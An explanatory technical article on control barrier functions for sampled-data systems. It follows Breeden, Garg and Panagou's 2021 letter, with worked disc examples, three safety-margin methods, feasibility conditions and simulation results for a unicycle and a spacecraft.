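# Control barrier functions for sampled-data systems: the work of Breeden, Garg and Panagou

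## What a control barrier function guarantees, and how sampling breaks it

A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for keeping a machine out of forbidden states, for example to stop a car from leaving its lane or a space telescope from turning towards the Sun. It turns a requirement about the whole future ("never go there") into an inequality that a controller can check at the present moment. Engineers have used the method on road vehicles, walking robots, robotic hands and teams of robots. It grew out of barrier certificates, which Stephen Prajna introduced to prove that a system with no free input stays safe. Wieland and Allgöwer then extended the idea to systems with an input, and Aaron Ames gave it its modern form (Breeden, 2024, *Constrained Control and Online Safety Filtering for Autonomous Space Systems*).

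The standard proof assumes that the controller updates its input continuously, which no digital controller does. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), Breeden, Garg and Panagou derived conditions under which the guarantee still holds with periodic updates. Joseph Breeden and Kunal Garg were then doctoral students in aerospace engineering at the University of Michigan, in Dimitra Panagou's research group. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2021, in volume 6 of *IEEE Control Systems Letters*, and at the Conference on Decision and Control in December 2021.

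### The guarantee in continuous time

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine at a moment, for instance its position and speed. The input u is what the controller can set, within some bounded set of allowed values U. The two together determine how the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the part of the motion that doesn't depend on the input, and g(x) gives the effect of the input. The input enters linearly, which matters later for computation.

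The designer describes safety with a barrier function h, where a state x is safe exactly when h(x) ≤ 0. (Many papers reverse the sign.) The safe states form the set S, whose boundary is where h(x) = 0. The aim is to make S forward invariant, meaning that a state that starts in S never leaves it.

The example used throughout is a point moving in the plane. The controller sets its velocity directly, so dx/dt = u, with speed at most 1. The point must stay inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin. A suitable barrier function is h = (|x|² − 1)/2, which equals −0.5 at the centre and 0 on the rim. By the chain rule, dh/dt = x · u, so h rises when the point moves outwards, and dh/dt is zero when the point moves at right angles to the radius.

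The continuous-time condition limits how fast h may rise:

dh/dt ≤ α(−h)

The rate function α is increasing and equals zero at zero, so h can rise quickly deep inside the safe set, where −h is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and it cannot rise at all on the boundary. With α(s) = s, a point at (0.5, 0) has h = −0.375 and can move outwards at up to 0.75. At (0.9, 0) the limit is about 0.106, and at (1, 0) it is zero. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one allowed input that meets the condition, as standing still does everywhere in the disc.

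This condition keeps the state safe. If α(s) = γs with a positive constant γ, the condition becomes dh/dt ≤ −γh, and integrating it gives h(t) ≤ h(0)e^(−γt). When h(0) is negative, this bound rises towards zero without reaching it, so h stays negative. For a general α, Breeden argues by contradiction. Suppose h were positive at some moment. Then α(−h) would be negative, so h would be falling and must have been higher a moment earlier. Repeating this argument back to the start gives a positive initial h, which contradicts the assumption that the state started inside S.

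That argument uses the condition slightly outside S as well as inside it. Enforcing the inequality only on S is not quite enough by itself, and Breeden gives the counterexample dz/dt = √|z| with z(0) = 0. One solution stays at zero forever and another grows as t²/4. If h = z and α(s) = √s, the condition holds at every safe state, but the second solution still leaves S. The version of the theorem in the 2021 letter excludes such cases by assuming that the dynamics and the control law are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that over small regions they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state.

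The condition is sufficient but not necessary for safety. Strictly, only the behaviour on the boundary matters, so the designer has much freedom in choosing α elsewhere. Breeden compares the slope of α to the bandwidth of a linear controller. A steep α lets the state move quickly towards the boundary and brake late, but it also needs faster sampling.

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h with respect to time before the input appears. In the disc example, the relative degree is one. For a spacecraft whose thrusters set its acceleration, a barrier function that depends only on position has relative degree two, because its first derivative contains the velocity but not the thrust. The controller therefore cannot directly change dh/dt to satisfy the barrier condition. The usual remedy is to build a new barrier function from the old one and its rate of change.

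### The safety filter

Most controllers exist to do something other than avoid danger, and the condition can sit on top of them. Let u_des be the input that the main controller wants to apply. A safety filter solves a small optimisation at the current state:

minimise |u − u_des|² over u in U, subject to dh/dt ≤ α(−h)

If the desired input already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed input that does. In the disc, if the controller commands full speed straight outward, (1, 0), from the point (0.9, 0), the filter changes the input to (0.106, 0). It does not change a command to move sideways from that point.

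Since dh/dt depends linearly on u, the condition is a linear constraint, and when the input limits are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program. Breeden puts the solution time for one with four variables at around 50 microseconds on a personal computer. A trajectory planner, by contrast, has to choose inputs for many future steps at once, and obstacles usually make its problem nonconvex. But the filter optimizes only the current input, so a vehicle can get stuck in front of an obstacle that a planner would have steered it around.

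The proof does not depend on where u_des comes from. The source may be a linear controller that ignores obstacles, a person at a joystick, or a learned policy with no guarantees of its own. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, name reinforcement learning as a typical case. Much of the method's appeal is that an engineer can replace the main controller without redoing the safety argument, which concerns only the model, the barrier function and the filter.

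### What happens between two samples

A computer reads the state, calculates an input, applies it, and repeats. With a fixed sampling period T, the readings come at times tₖ = kT, and the input uₖ stays constant from tₖ until tₖ₊₁, which is called a zero-order hold. The machine keeps moving continuously between readings. In an earlier paper on the problem, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames point out that this combination of continuous motion and sampled control is less common in theory than a purely continuous model but closer to most real control systems.

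How much sampling matters depends on the update rate. A factory robot may recompute its input 100 times a second or more. Spacecraft outside low Earth orbit mostly need slow, radiation-hardened processors, and Breeden says 1 to 10 updates a second is more likely for them. Sampling also repeatedly caused problems in Breeden's own simulations.

In the disc example with T = 0.1 seconds, suppose the point is on the rim at (1, 0) and the main controller outputs u = (0, 1), along the tangent. There dh/dt = x · u = 0 and α(−h) = α(0) = 0, so the input satisfies the barrier condition. A continuous controller would begin to turn the velocity immediately, and the point would follow the circle. The sampled controller holds u constant, so after a time τ the point is at (1, τ), where h = τ²/2. This is positive for every τ above zero, so the point leaves the disc immediately, and h reaches 0.005 by the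 next sample.

The excursion looks negligible, about half a percent of the radius, but it can build up. Suppose the main controller always wants to go round at full speed along the tangent, and the filter uses α(s) = s on both sides of zero, so that outside the disc it steers the point back in. Working out one period gives

hₖ₊₁ = (1 − T)hₖ + T²/2

and the value settles at h = T/2 = 0.05, ten times the first overshoot. The point ends up circling at a radius of about 1.049, permanently outside the set that the filter is there to protect, although every input satisfied the condition at the moment of sampling.

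A steeper α pulls the point back harder but causes a different problem, which illustrates Breeden's remark about bandwidth. With α(s) = 20s, a point at (0.95, 0) has h = −0.04875, so dh/dt may be as large as 0.975. Driving straight out at full speed gives dh/dt = 0.95, which is within the limit. One period later the point is at (1.05, 0), having crossed the rim at right angles.

In both cases, the theorem needs the inequality to hold at all times, but the filter enforces it only at the samples. Brunke and colleagues make the same point about safety filters in general, noting that the calculation certifies only the first instant of each period. They also note that filters run this way have worked on many real machines, especially with short sampling periods. The disc example is consistent with this, since the overshoot shrinks with T. But the overshoot does not vanish for any positive T, so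 shortening the period does not restore the guarantee.

### Checking only from one sample to the next

An obvious response is to drop the derivative and predict where the state will be at the next sample. A condition of this kind, known from work on discrete-time systems, is

h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) ≤ −γh(xₖ), with γ between 0 and 1 (zero excluded)

If h(xₖ) ≤ 0, then h(xₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − γ)h(xₖ) ≤ 0, so every sample is safe. In the disc, this test correctly rejects the tangential step from (1, 0), which would raise h from 0 to 0.005.

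It fails in another example, where the unit disc is an obstacle, the safe region is everything outside it, and h = (1 − |x|²)/2. The point now moves much faster, starting at (−1.5, 0) with velocity (30, 0) and reaching (1.5, 0) after 0.1 seconds. At both samples h = −0.625, so the change in h is zero and the step passes for every permitted γ. But between the samples the point goes straight through the middle of the obstacle. It enters after about 0.017 seconds and leaves after about 0.083, so it spends two thirds of the period inside.

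The derivative test would have rejected this step, because dh/dt = 45 at the first sample and the limit with α(s) = s is 0.625. Each test accepts a step that the other rejects, so neither is safe to rely on alone. Breeden and colleagues cite a 2020 conference paper by Yang, Belta and Tron for the failure between samples. Another practical drawback of the discrete-time test is that h(xₖ₊₁) is generally not linear in the input, so the filter may no longer be a quadratic program.

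### The problem the letter sets out to solve

What one would like is a test that uses only the sampled state, stays linear in the input, and covers the whole period up to the next sample. Breeden and colleagues state this as their Problem 1. Find a function φ(T, x) of the sampling period and the state such that, if the controller holds each input uₖ for one period and each satisfies

dh/dt ≤ φ(T, xₖ), with dh/dt evaluated at the sampled state xₖ and input uₖ,

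then S is forward invariant. The check happens only at the samples, but the conclusion is about all times, including those in between. The left-hand side is the same as before, and the right-hand side contains no input, so the safety filter keeps its form. Only the limit changes, from α(−h) to something stricter.

In the disc example with T = 0.1, a valid φ must be −0.05 or lower at (1, 0), where the continuous-time limit was 0. A full-speed input whose outward component is u₁ leads to h = 0.1u₁ + 0.005 after one period, which is zero or less only if u₁ is at most −0.05. A point travelling at full speed therefore has to aim about three degrees inside the tangent. A φ far below −0.05 would also be safe, but it would push the point away from the rim unnecessarily, and below −1 no allowed input could comply.

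In the disc example, the threshold can be found by hand because the motion between samples is a straight line at known speed. For a general system, the designer needs a bound that covers every possible motion of the state during one sampling period, and a crude bound can make φ so low that the filter is useless. Shaw Cortez and colleagues had already given a valid φ, with a correction that grows exponentially in T. The letter's three methods are intended to need a smaller correction.

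## Choosing a condition: three margins and what each costs

Each condition in the 2021 letter has the same form:

φ(T, x) = α(−h(x)) − ν(T, x)

This is the continuous-time limit on dh/dt, minus an allowance for what may happen before the next sample. Breeden and colleagues call this allowance, ν, the controller margin. A larger ν requires a stronger input at the same state, and if ν is too large, no allowed input is strong enough. A global margin is one constant that holds for the whole safe set. A local margin is computed from bounds that hold only near the current state. It is never larger than the global margin, but it takes extra computation.

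Sampling also costs room. On the boundary α(−h) is zero, so φ = −ν, and h has to be falling there at the moment of sampling. The limit φ is zero only on some surface inside the safe set. The physical margin δ is the greatest depth of that surface, measured in h:

δ(T) = the largest value of −h(x) among safe states with φ(T, x) = 0

When ν is constant, δ = α⁻¹(ν). Tangential motion in the disc has dh/dt = 0, so δ determines how far out the filter still accepts a purely tangential command. Between that radius and the rim, the filter turns the command inwards. δ is in units of h, so a designer has to convert it into a distance.

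### The earlier bound and its exponential

The starting point is a margin that Shaw Cortez, Oetomo and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems*, derived for a robotic hand that must not lose its grip on an object. To read it, split dh/dt into a(x) + b(x)u, where a = ∇h · f is the part that doesn't depend on the input and b = ∇h · g multiplies the input. As the state moves away from the sampled state xₖ, the values of a, b and α(−h) all drift. Their Lipschitz constants l_a, l_b and l_α limit the drift per unit of distance. In the letter's notation the margin is

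ν0 = (l1Δ/l2)(e^(l2·T) − 1)

with these constants:

- Δ is the top speed of the state, the largest value of |f(x) + g(x)u|.
- l1 = l_a + l_b·u_max + l_α, where u_max is the size of the largest allowed input. It limits how fast the two sides of the safety condition can drift apart, per unit of distance.
- l2 = l_a + l_b·u_max, the same sum without the term for α.

ν0 is l1 multiplied by (Δ/l2)(e^(l2·T) − 1), which bounds how far the state can move from xₖ in one period.

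In the disc example, a = 0 and b = x, so l_a = 0 and l_b = 1, and both u_max and Δ are 1. With α(s) = s, the function α(−h) = (1 − |x|²)/2 has slope |x|. A point on the rim could reach radius 1.1 within one period of 0.1 seconds, so the constants have to hold out to that radius, and l_α = 1.1. This gives l1 = 2.1, l2 = 1 and ν0 = 2.1 × 0.1052 = 0.221. (Shaw Cortez and colleagues have the constant for α in the exponent where the letter has the one for b. Here that would change ν0 only to 0.222.)

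The exponential comes from a standard theorem about how far two solutions of a differential equation can drift apart. Two moving states can separate exponentially because a small gap between them can change their speeds and so widen the gap. But as Breeden and colleagues point out, the sampled state xₖ is constant, so a state whose speed never exceeds Δ is at most TΔ away from it after time T.

Using TΔ instead of the exponential bound reduces the margin more as l2T grows. For the disc, the exponential bound is only 5 percent larger than TΔ, but it is about 29 times TΔ at l2T = 5 and about 2,200 times TΔ at l2T = 10.

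An exponential can still be the better bound when the designer knows the speed only at the sampled state. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, multiply that speed by (e^(LT) − 1)/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. If dx/dt = x, with x = 1 at the sample and T = 0.1, the state moves 0.105, exactly as this formula gives, whereas T times the top speed during the period is 0.111. In ν0, however, Δ already bounds the speed everywhere, so the exponential counts the same acceleration twice.

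### Methods 1 and 2: keeping the continuous-time condition true

Method 1 puts TΔ in place of the exponential bound:

ν1 = l1TΔ

The proof bounds the gap dh/dt − α(−h), which must be at most zero at all times for the continuous-time theorem to apply. At each sample, the condition dh/dt ≤ α(−h) − l1TΔ makes the gap at most −l1TΔ. Until the next sample, the input is constant and the state moves at most TΔ, so the gap grows by at most l1TΔ and stays at or below zero. The state therefore stays in S by the continuous-time theorem.

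In the disc, ν1 = 2.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.21. The local margin is also 0.21 on the rim but falls to 0.11 at the centre, where α(−h) is flatter. Using the local margin moves the outermost tangential path outward slightly, from radius 0.76 to 0.79. The global version needs only a few constants and one multiplication, and *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) uses it in a controller for cars.

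Lipschitz constants combine the worst drift of a, of b and of α(−h), even if the three never occur together. Method 2 looks for the worst total change directly. For a sampled state x, a state z that the machine can reach from it within one period, and an input u, define

υ(x, z, u) = [a(z) − a(x)] + [b(z) − b(x)]u − α(−h(z)) + α(−h(x))

and let ν2 be the largest value of υ over all such z and u. (The global version also maximises over x.) The proof is the same as for Method 1, since the gap can't grow by more than its largest possible growth. Changes of opposite sign now cancel, so ν2 is never larger than ν1. The price is an optimisation over a set of reachable states, which someone has to calculate or enclose in a larger set.

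Cancellation does little to reduce the margin for the disc. In the worst case, a point starts on the rim and moves straight out to radius 1.1. Its dh/dt rises by 0.1 and α(−h) falls by (1.21 − 1)/2 = 0.105. Both changes increase the margin, so ν2 = 0.205. This is slightly smaller than Method 1's margin because the slope of α(−h) averages 1.05 along this path, while Method 1 uses the maximum of 1.1 throughout.

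### Method 3: bounding h itself

Methods 1 and 2 keep dh/dt ≤ α(−h) true at every instant, which is more than safety requires, since h only has to stay at or below zero. Method 3 starts instead from the discrete-time condition h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) ≤ −γh(xₖ). It replaces h(xₖ₊₁) with the linear approximation h(xₖ) + T·dh/dt, which makes the condition linear in the input. A bound on the second derivative of h accounts for both the approximation error and the behavior of h between samples.

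Let η be the largest value that d²h/dt² can take over the states reachable within the period and all allowed inputs, or zero if that value is negative. The condition is dh/dt ≤ φ3 at the sample, with

φ3 = −(γ/T)h(xₖ) − ½Tη, where 0 < γ ≤ 1

The proof integrates twice. Let τ be the time since the sample, between 0 and T. Because the second derivative is at most η, one integration gives

dh/dt at time τ ≤ (dh/dt at the sample) + ητ

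and another gives

h(τ) ≤ h(xₖ) + τ·(dh/dt at the sample) + ½ητ²

Now substitute the condition, which says that dh/dt at the sample is at most −(γ/T)h(xₖ) − ½Tη:

h(τ) ≤ (1 − γτ/T)·h(xₖ) − ½ητ(T − τ)

If h(xₖ) ≤ 0, both terms are zero or negative, the first because γτ/T never exceeds 1 and the second because η ≥ 0 and τ ≤ T. So h(τ) ≤ 0 throughout the period. At τ = T the second term is zero, which leaves h(xₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − γ)h(xₖ), the discrete-time test again. The next period therefore starts from a safe state, and the argument repeats.

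Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, use the local version of Method 3 in a safety filter, and their derivation shows where the ½T comes from. A margin ν contributes −ντ to the bound on h, and the curvature contributes +½ητ². Their sum is zero or negative when ν is at least ½ητ. This must hold for every τ up to T, so the smallest margin this argument allows is ½ηT.

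They also state the limit on γ as a limit on the slope of α, which may not exceed 1/T. The earlier example with α(s) = 20s broke this limit, since 1/T was 10. Subtracting the margin of 0.05 would not have made it safe, because the point at (0.95, 0) could still have moved outwards at a speed of 0.97, to a radius of about 1.047.

The rule that η is never negative also matters. In the earlier example, a point jumped across a circular obstacle at speed 30 and was safe at both samples, with d²h/dt² = −900. If η could take that value, the margin would be −45, and with γ = 1 the limit on dh/dt would be 6.25 + 45 = 51.25. The step has dh/dt = 45, so the filter would accept it. With η = 0 the limit is 6.25, and the filter rejects it.

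Liu and colleagues apply the same correction to barrier functions of higher relative degree. For a linear rate function α(s) = λs, their condition amounts to Method 3 with γ = 1 − e^(−λT), applied to the last in a chain of functions built from h and its derivatives. They bound the absolute value of the second derivative, so their margin also allows for downward curvature, even though such curvature is harmless.

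Their simulations show that the margin can make the optimisation infeasible. A wheeled robot had to get round an obstacle and reach a target within five seconds. Under the uncorrected condition, it cut through the obstacle from two starting headings. The corrected condition prevented this, but from all four headings they discuss, the robot reached a state where the optimisation had no solution. They then added a variable that relaxes the condition, and the robot reached the target safely in every case. In the notation used here, this variable raises γ towards 1 when the constraints conflict.

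### Why the third margin is at most half the first

Breeden and colleagues prove that ν3 ≤ ½ν1 (their Theorem 4). The second derivative of h is the rate at which a(x) + b(x)u changes as the state moves. That expression changes by at most l2 = l_a + l_b·u_max per unit of distance, and the state covers at most Δ units of distance per second, so η ≤ l2Δ. Therefore

ν3 = ½Tη ≤ ½T·l2Δ = ½(ν1 − l_α·TΔ)

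Method 1 allows for a whole period's drift from the first instant. Method 3 has a factor of one half because it treats the drift in dh/dt as building up from zero, which halves its average effect on h. The α term disappears because Method 3 doesn't require the continuous-time condition to hold between samples. The proof also lets anyone who has the constants for Method 1 use ½T·l2Δ as a margin for Method 3 without calculating second derivatives.

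The letter has no such theorem for Method 2. Method 2's margin can benefit from cancellations that a bound on the second derivative does not capture, so Breeden and colleagues compare the two margins by simulation.

The physical margins differ more than the controller margins do. For Method 1, δ1 = α⁻¹(l1TΔ). Near zero a Lipschitz α is no steeper than some line Γs, so δ1 is at least l1TΔ/Γ and shrinks only in proportion to T. In Method 3 the rate function is α(s) = (γ/T)s, so

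δ3 = (T/γ)·ν3 = T²η/(2γ)

One factor of T comes from the margin and the other from the rate function, which gets steeper as the period gets shorter.

### The margins in the disc

In the disc, d²h/dt² = |u|², which is at most 1, so η = 1 and ν3 = 0.05. Theorem 4's bound gives the same value, ½(0.21 − 0.11). The table compares the global margins for T = 0.1.

| Condition | Rate function | ν | δ | Largest radius for a tangential command |
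|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw Cortez and colleagues | α(s) = s | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.75 |
| Method 1 | α(s) = s | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Method 2 | α(s) = s | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.77 |
| Method 3, γ = 0.1 | α(s) = s | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Method 3, γ = 1 | α(s) = 10s | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

With γ = 1, Method 3 is exact for a point moving at full speed. From radius 0.995, where |x|² = 0.99, a tangential step of length 0.1 ends on the boundary, at |x|² = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. A full-speed tangential step from any further out would end outside. On the boundary, the limit is φ3 = −0.05, which matches the highest safe value from the hand calculation.

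For slower motion, Method 3 is too strict. A point at rest on the rim is safe, but its dh/dt is 0, which is above −0.05, so the filter makes it move inwards. The margin has to cover every allowed input, as Chaubey and colleagues note, because the controller calculates it before the filter chooses one.

δ marks where the filter begins to alter a tangential command, but the state can still travel beyond that point. The main controller that always commands full speed around the circle shows this. Under the uncorrected condition, the point ended up circling at radius 1.049. Under Method 3 with γ = 1, it is exactly on the rim at every sample and cuts across short chords of the circle in between. Under Method 1, it settles at a sampled radius of about 0.82. Under both methods, the point travels further out than the value in the table's last column, because h falls at the start of each period and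 rises again before the end.

Reducing T from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts δ1 by a factor of about 10, from 0.21 to 0.020, and δ3 by a factor of 100, from 0.005 to 0.00005. Method 1 with α(s) = s would need about 400 updates a second to reach the 0.005 that Method 3 achieves with 10.

### Is the advantage only a steeper α?

Only part of Method 3's smaller δ comes from the method itself. With γ = 1, Method 3 uses α(s) = 10s, while the other methods use α(s) = s, and a steeper rate function always lets the state come closer to the boundary. At the same slope, switching from Method 1 to Method 3 reduces δ from 0.21 to 0.05, a factor of about four. The steeper slope reduces it by another factor of ten, to 0.005.

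But Method 1 can't use a steep α in the same way. With α(s) = ks, the Lipschitz constant of α(−h) becomes 1.1k, and the margins are

ν1 = 0.1 × (1 + 1.1k) = 0.1 + 0.11k

δ1 = ν1/k = 0.1/k + 0.11

However large k is, δ1 never falls below 0.11, so the filter never accepts a tangential command beyond radius 0.88. The controller margin ν1, however, grows without limit as k increases. At k = 10, the slope used in Method 3, ν1 is 1.2. The condition then requires dh/dt ≤ −1.2 on the rim, but driving straight inwards at full speed gives only −1. The largest k that leaves an allowed input everywhere is about 8.2, which limits tangential commands to radius 0.87.

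Breeden and colleagues make the same point in general terms. If Methods 1 and 2 or the earlier bound used the slope γ/T, the constant l_α would grow as 1/T and cancel the gain. For the earlier bound, δ approaches its lowest value only as the slope of α becomes infinite, which no controller can implement. Method 3 avoids this because α doesn't appear in its margin.

Consistent with this result, the group's later tutorial, *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023), sets out only the earlier bound and Method 3 in full and refers readers to the letter for the other two methods. Method 3 is the natural default for a designer who can bound the second derivative of h or already has the constants for Method 1, with γ = 1 if the aim is to use as much of the safe set as possible. Method 2 is worth trying when the reachable states are easy to calculate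 and the changes in the condition are likely to cancel.

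## Running the controller: computation, feasibility and simulation results

To use one of the three conditions, a designer bounds the states the machine can reach within one period, computes a margin from that bound, checks that at least one permitted input will always satisfy the condition, and runs the filter. The bound and the margin are manageable to compute for small systems. The check is harder to meet. For both machines that Breeden and colleagues simulated, no permitted input satisfies the condition in parts of the safe set, even under Method 3.

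### From reachable states to a margin

Computing a local margin requires the set of states reachable from xₖ within one period. Breeden and colleagues computed this set exactly for a unicycle, a simple vehicle that drives forwards and steers. For most nonlinear systems, computing the exact set at every sample is too slow, so a larger set must be used instead, which may increase the margin.

A convenient larger set is the ball of radius TΔ around xₖ, where Δ is the top speed during the period. Finding Δ looks circular, because the top speed depends on where the state can go. But the speed rises by at most l_f + l_g·u_max per unit of distance, where l_f and l_g are the Lipschitz constants of f and g, so

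Δ ≤ |f(xₖ)| + |g(xₖ)|u_max + (l_f + l_g·u_max)TΔ

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ (|f(xₖ)| + |g(xₖ)|u_max) / (1 − (l_f + l_g·u_max)T)

The formula gives a bound only if its denominator is positive, and the bound can be loose. The simulated unicycle has a top speed of about 5, but the formula gives 10 at T = 0.1 seconds and no bound from about T = 0.2 seconds.

Computing a margin requires maximising over the reachable states. A global margin is computed only once, before the machine starts, and each one took under a minute. A local margin is computed at every sample. In MATLAB on a 3.5 GHz computer, the local margins for Methods 1, 2 and 3 took about 0.028, 0.026 and 0.018 seconds for the unicycle, and 0.058, 0.071 and 0.045 seconds for a spacecraft. With T = 0.1 seconds, the slowest of these takes about 71 percent of the sampling period.

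The model ignores this delay by assuming that the new input takes effect at the moment of sampling. In the disc example, Method 3 with γ = 1 lets a point at (0.9, 0) move straight outward at full speed, because it will be on the rim at the next sample, when the filter can turn it round. If the new input arrives 0.045 seconds late, the point will have reached radius 1.045, past the rim. A local margin that takes this long to compute can therefore invalidate the safety guarantee unless the designer also models the delay.

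A global margin avoids most of the delay, because the controller only has to solve the quadratic program. Breeden used global bounds in later work for simplicity, noting that the local ones had been among the harder parts of the 2021 method to implement.

### Does a permitted input always exist?

The guarantee holds only while the filter has a solution. If no input in U satisfies the condition at some sample, the theorems no longer apply. The March 2021 preprint of the letter includes a test for Method 3 (Theorem 5), which Breeden and colleagues left out of the version deposited with the US National Science Foundation.

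Let M be the largest value of d²h/dt² over all safe states and permitted inputs. Suppose that for some positive constants Γ and m, every safe state has a permitted input with

dh/dt ≤ −Γh(x) − m

The constant m is a reserve of control: even on the boundary, the machine can make h fall at a rate of at least m. The theorem concludes that Method 3 has a solution at every safe state if

T ≤ min{γ/Γ, 2m/M}

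To prove this, it is enough that the input just described also meets Method 3's limit, −(γ/T)h − ½TM. That is the case when

(γ/T − Γ)h ≤ m − ½TM

If T ≤ γ/Γ, the left-hand side is at most zero because h ≤ 0. If T ≤ 2m/M, the right-hand side is at least zero. The inequality therefore holds when T satisfies both limits.

In the disc, driving straight inwards at full speed gives dh/dt = −|x|. With Γ = 1, the largest possible m is the minimum of |x| + (1 − |x|²)/2 over the disc, which is 0.5 and occurs at the centre. Since M = 1, the theorem allows any T up to 1 second when γ = 1.

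That limit happens to be exact. At the centre, dh/dt is zero for every input, but Method 3 requires it to be at most 0.5/T − T/2, which is negative when T exceeds 1. The filter then has no solution at the centre, even though this is the safest place in the disc and the moving point could stand still there. This happens because the margin allows for a full-speed input, which would carry the point out of the disc if held for more than a second.

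### The two simulated machines

Breeden and colleagues tested the conditions only in simulation, on two systems with T = 0.1 seconds. In each, a main controller that ignored the obstacle steered towards a target, and a safety filter corrected its commands. They ran seven versions of the filter: the local and global forms of the three methods, and the global bound of Shaw Cortez and colleagues. The simulated systems followed exactly the equations that the filter used, so the tests included no modelling error or disturbance.

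The unicycle had to drive round a disc of radius 10. Its inputs were its forward speed, between 0 and 5, and its turning rate, between −0.25 and 0.25. A barrier function based on position alone would leave the turning rate out of dh/dt, so the letter uses one that includes the heading. If r is the distance from the obstacle's centre and w is the angle, in radians, between the heading and the direction straight away from that centre, then

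h = 10 − √(r² − w²)

A vehicle facing away from the obstacle is safe at r = 10 or more. A vehicle facing straight towards it has w = π and must stay beyond about r = 10.48.

The spacecraft had to turn an instrument towards a target while keeping it at least 36 degrees from a fixed direction, such as that of the Sun. The input was the angular acceleration, limited to 0.01 on each axis. Write κ for the cosine of the angle between the instrument and the forbidden direction, minus the cosine of 36 degrees, and v for the rate of change of κ. The barrier function is

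h = κ + 100v|v|

When the instrument is approaching the forbidden cone, the added term is how much further κ would change before the instrument stopped if it braked at a rate of 0.005. Breeden and colleagues also limited the angular velocity to 0.2 on each axis, because the global margins would otherwise be infinite. Enforcing this limit only requires the quadratic program to include a simple bound on the angular velocity at the next sample.

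Neither machine passes the feasibility test over its whole safe set. For example, when the unicycle is on the boundary with w at about 91 degrees, it is driving almost along the edge of the obstacle. Its forward speed then has no immediate effect on h, and turning away at the full rate lowers h by only 0.04 per second, while Method 3's global margin requires 0.13. Theorem 5 could cover this state only if the sampling period were about 0.03 seconds or less. The unicycle is not in danger there because it can stop, which is a sensible fallback for this vehicle whenever the filter has no solution.

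The spacecraft's problem is worse, and faster sampling doesn't cure it. Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = v + 200|v| · dv/dt

The input acts only through dv/dt, so when v = 0 it has no effect on dh/dt, which is zero. But on the boundary Method 3 requires dh/dt ≤ −ν3, and −ν3 is negative for any T. So there is no reserve m, and Theorem 5 cannot apply. Breeden's dissertation shows that the same problem occurs at nearby states, where the required braking grows without limit as v approaches zero. On the boundary with v = 0.01, for instance, the global margin requires v to fall at a rate of 0.065, but the actuators can provide about 0.01.

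Breeden acknowledges that the 2021 simulation of Method 3 happened to avoid these states. In *Autonomous Spacecraft Attitude Reorientation Using Robust Sampled-Data Control Barrier Functions*, Breeden and Panagou later extended the approach to constraints of relative degree two with limited inputs.

### Which runs failed, and why

The global controller margins at T = 0.1 seconds differ enormously:

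| Condition | Unicycle | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw Cortez and colleagues | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 |
| Method 1 | 570 | 2.9 |
| Method 2 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Method 3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The first entry is so large because the product l2T in the exponential is about 114 for the unicycle.

The unicycle turned away from its target under the bound of Shaw Cortez and colleagues and under both forms of Method 1, but went round the obstacle under both forms of Methods 2 and 3. The failure is unsurprising given the size of the global margin for Method 1. With α(s) = s, the condition is dh/dt ≤ −h − 570, and a vehicle with a top speed of 5 can lower h by only about 5 per second. The filter therefore has a solution only when the vehicle is more than about 570 units from the obstacle.

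The spacecraft eventually diverged from its target under the bound of Shaw Cortez and colleagues and under the global forms of Methods 1 and 2, because the filter no longer had a solution. When the spacecraft is at rest, dh/dt = 0 whatever the input, so the filter has a solution only if −h is at least as large as the method's margin. The largest possible value of −h is 1.81, reached when the instrument points directly away from the forbidden direction. Method 1's global margin is 2.9, so its filter never has a solution at rest. Method 2's filter has none at rest when the instrument points within about 94 degrees of the forbidden direction. For Method 3 that angle is about 37 degrees, only one degree wider than the forbidden cone. The spacecraft has to come to rest to settle on its target, so the larger margins are likely to cause trouble at the end of the manoeuvre.

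With local margins, Methods 1 and 2 did complete the spacecraft's turn. Breeden and colleagues also recomputed every margin along the path taken under the local form of Method 3. Method 1's margins were always at least twice as large as Method 3's, as Theorem 4 guarantees, and usually about ten times as large. Method 2's margins were also always larger than Method 3's, though no theorem guarantees this.

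Along the spacecraft's path, Method 3's global margin was larger than the local margins of Methods 1 and 2. The global form of Method 3 still brought the instrument closer to the forbidden cone than either of them, because its rate function had a slope of 10 and theirs had a slope of 1. This form worked in both simulations, which is useful to designers because its margin is computed in advance and takes little computation.

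### Physical margins and the corridor

The difference in slope makes the simulated paths an uneven comparison. The letter's figures for the physical margin are fairer, because they give every other method the lowest value that any choice of α could approach, even if no controller could use that α:

| Condition | Unicycle, T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 | Spacecraft, T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
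|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw Cortez and colleagues | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 | 9.8 | 0.23 | 0.021 |
| Method 1 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Method 2 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 | 0.81 | 0.082 | 0.0082 |
| Method 3 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

(The entry of 1.2 × 10⁴² is probably a misprint. The letter's other figures imply about 10⁴⁷, which is no more usable.)

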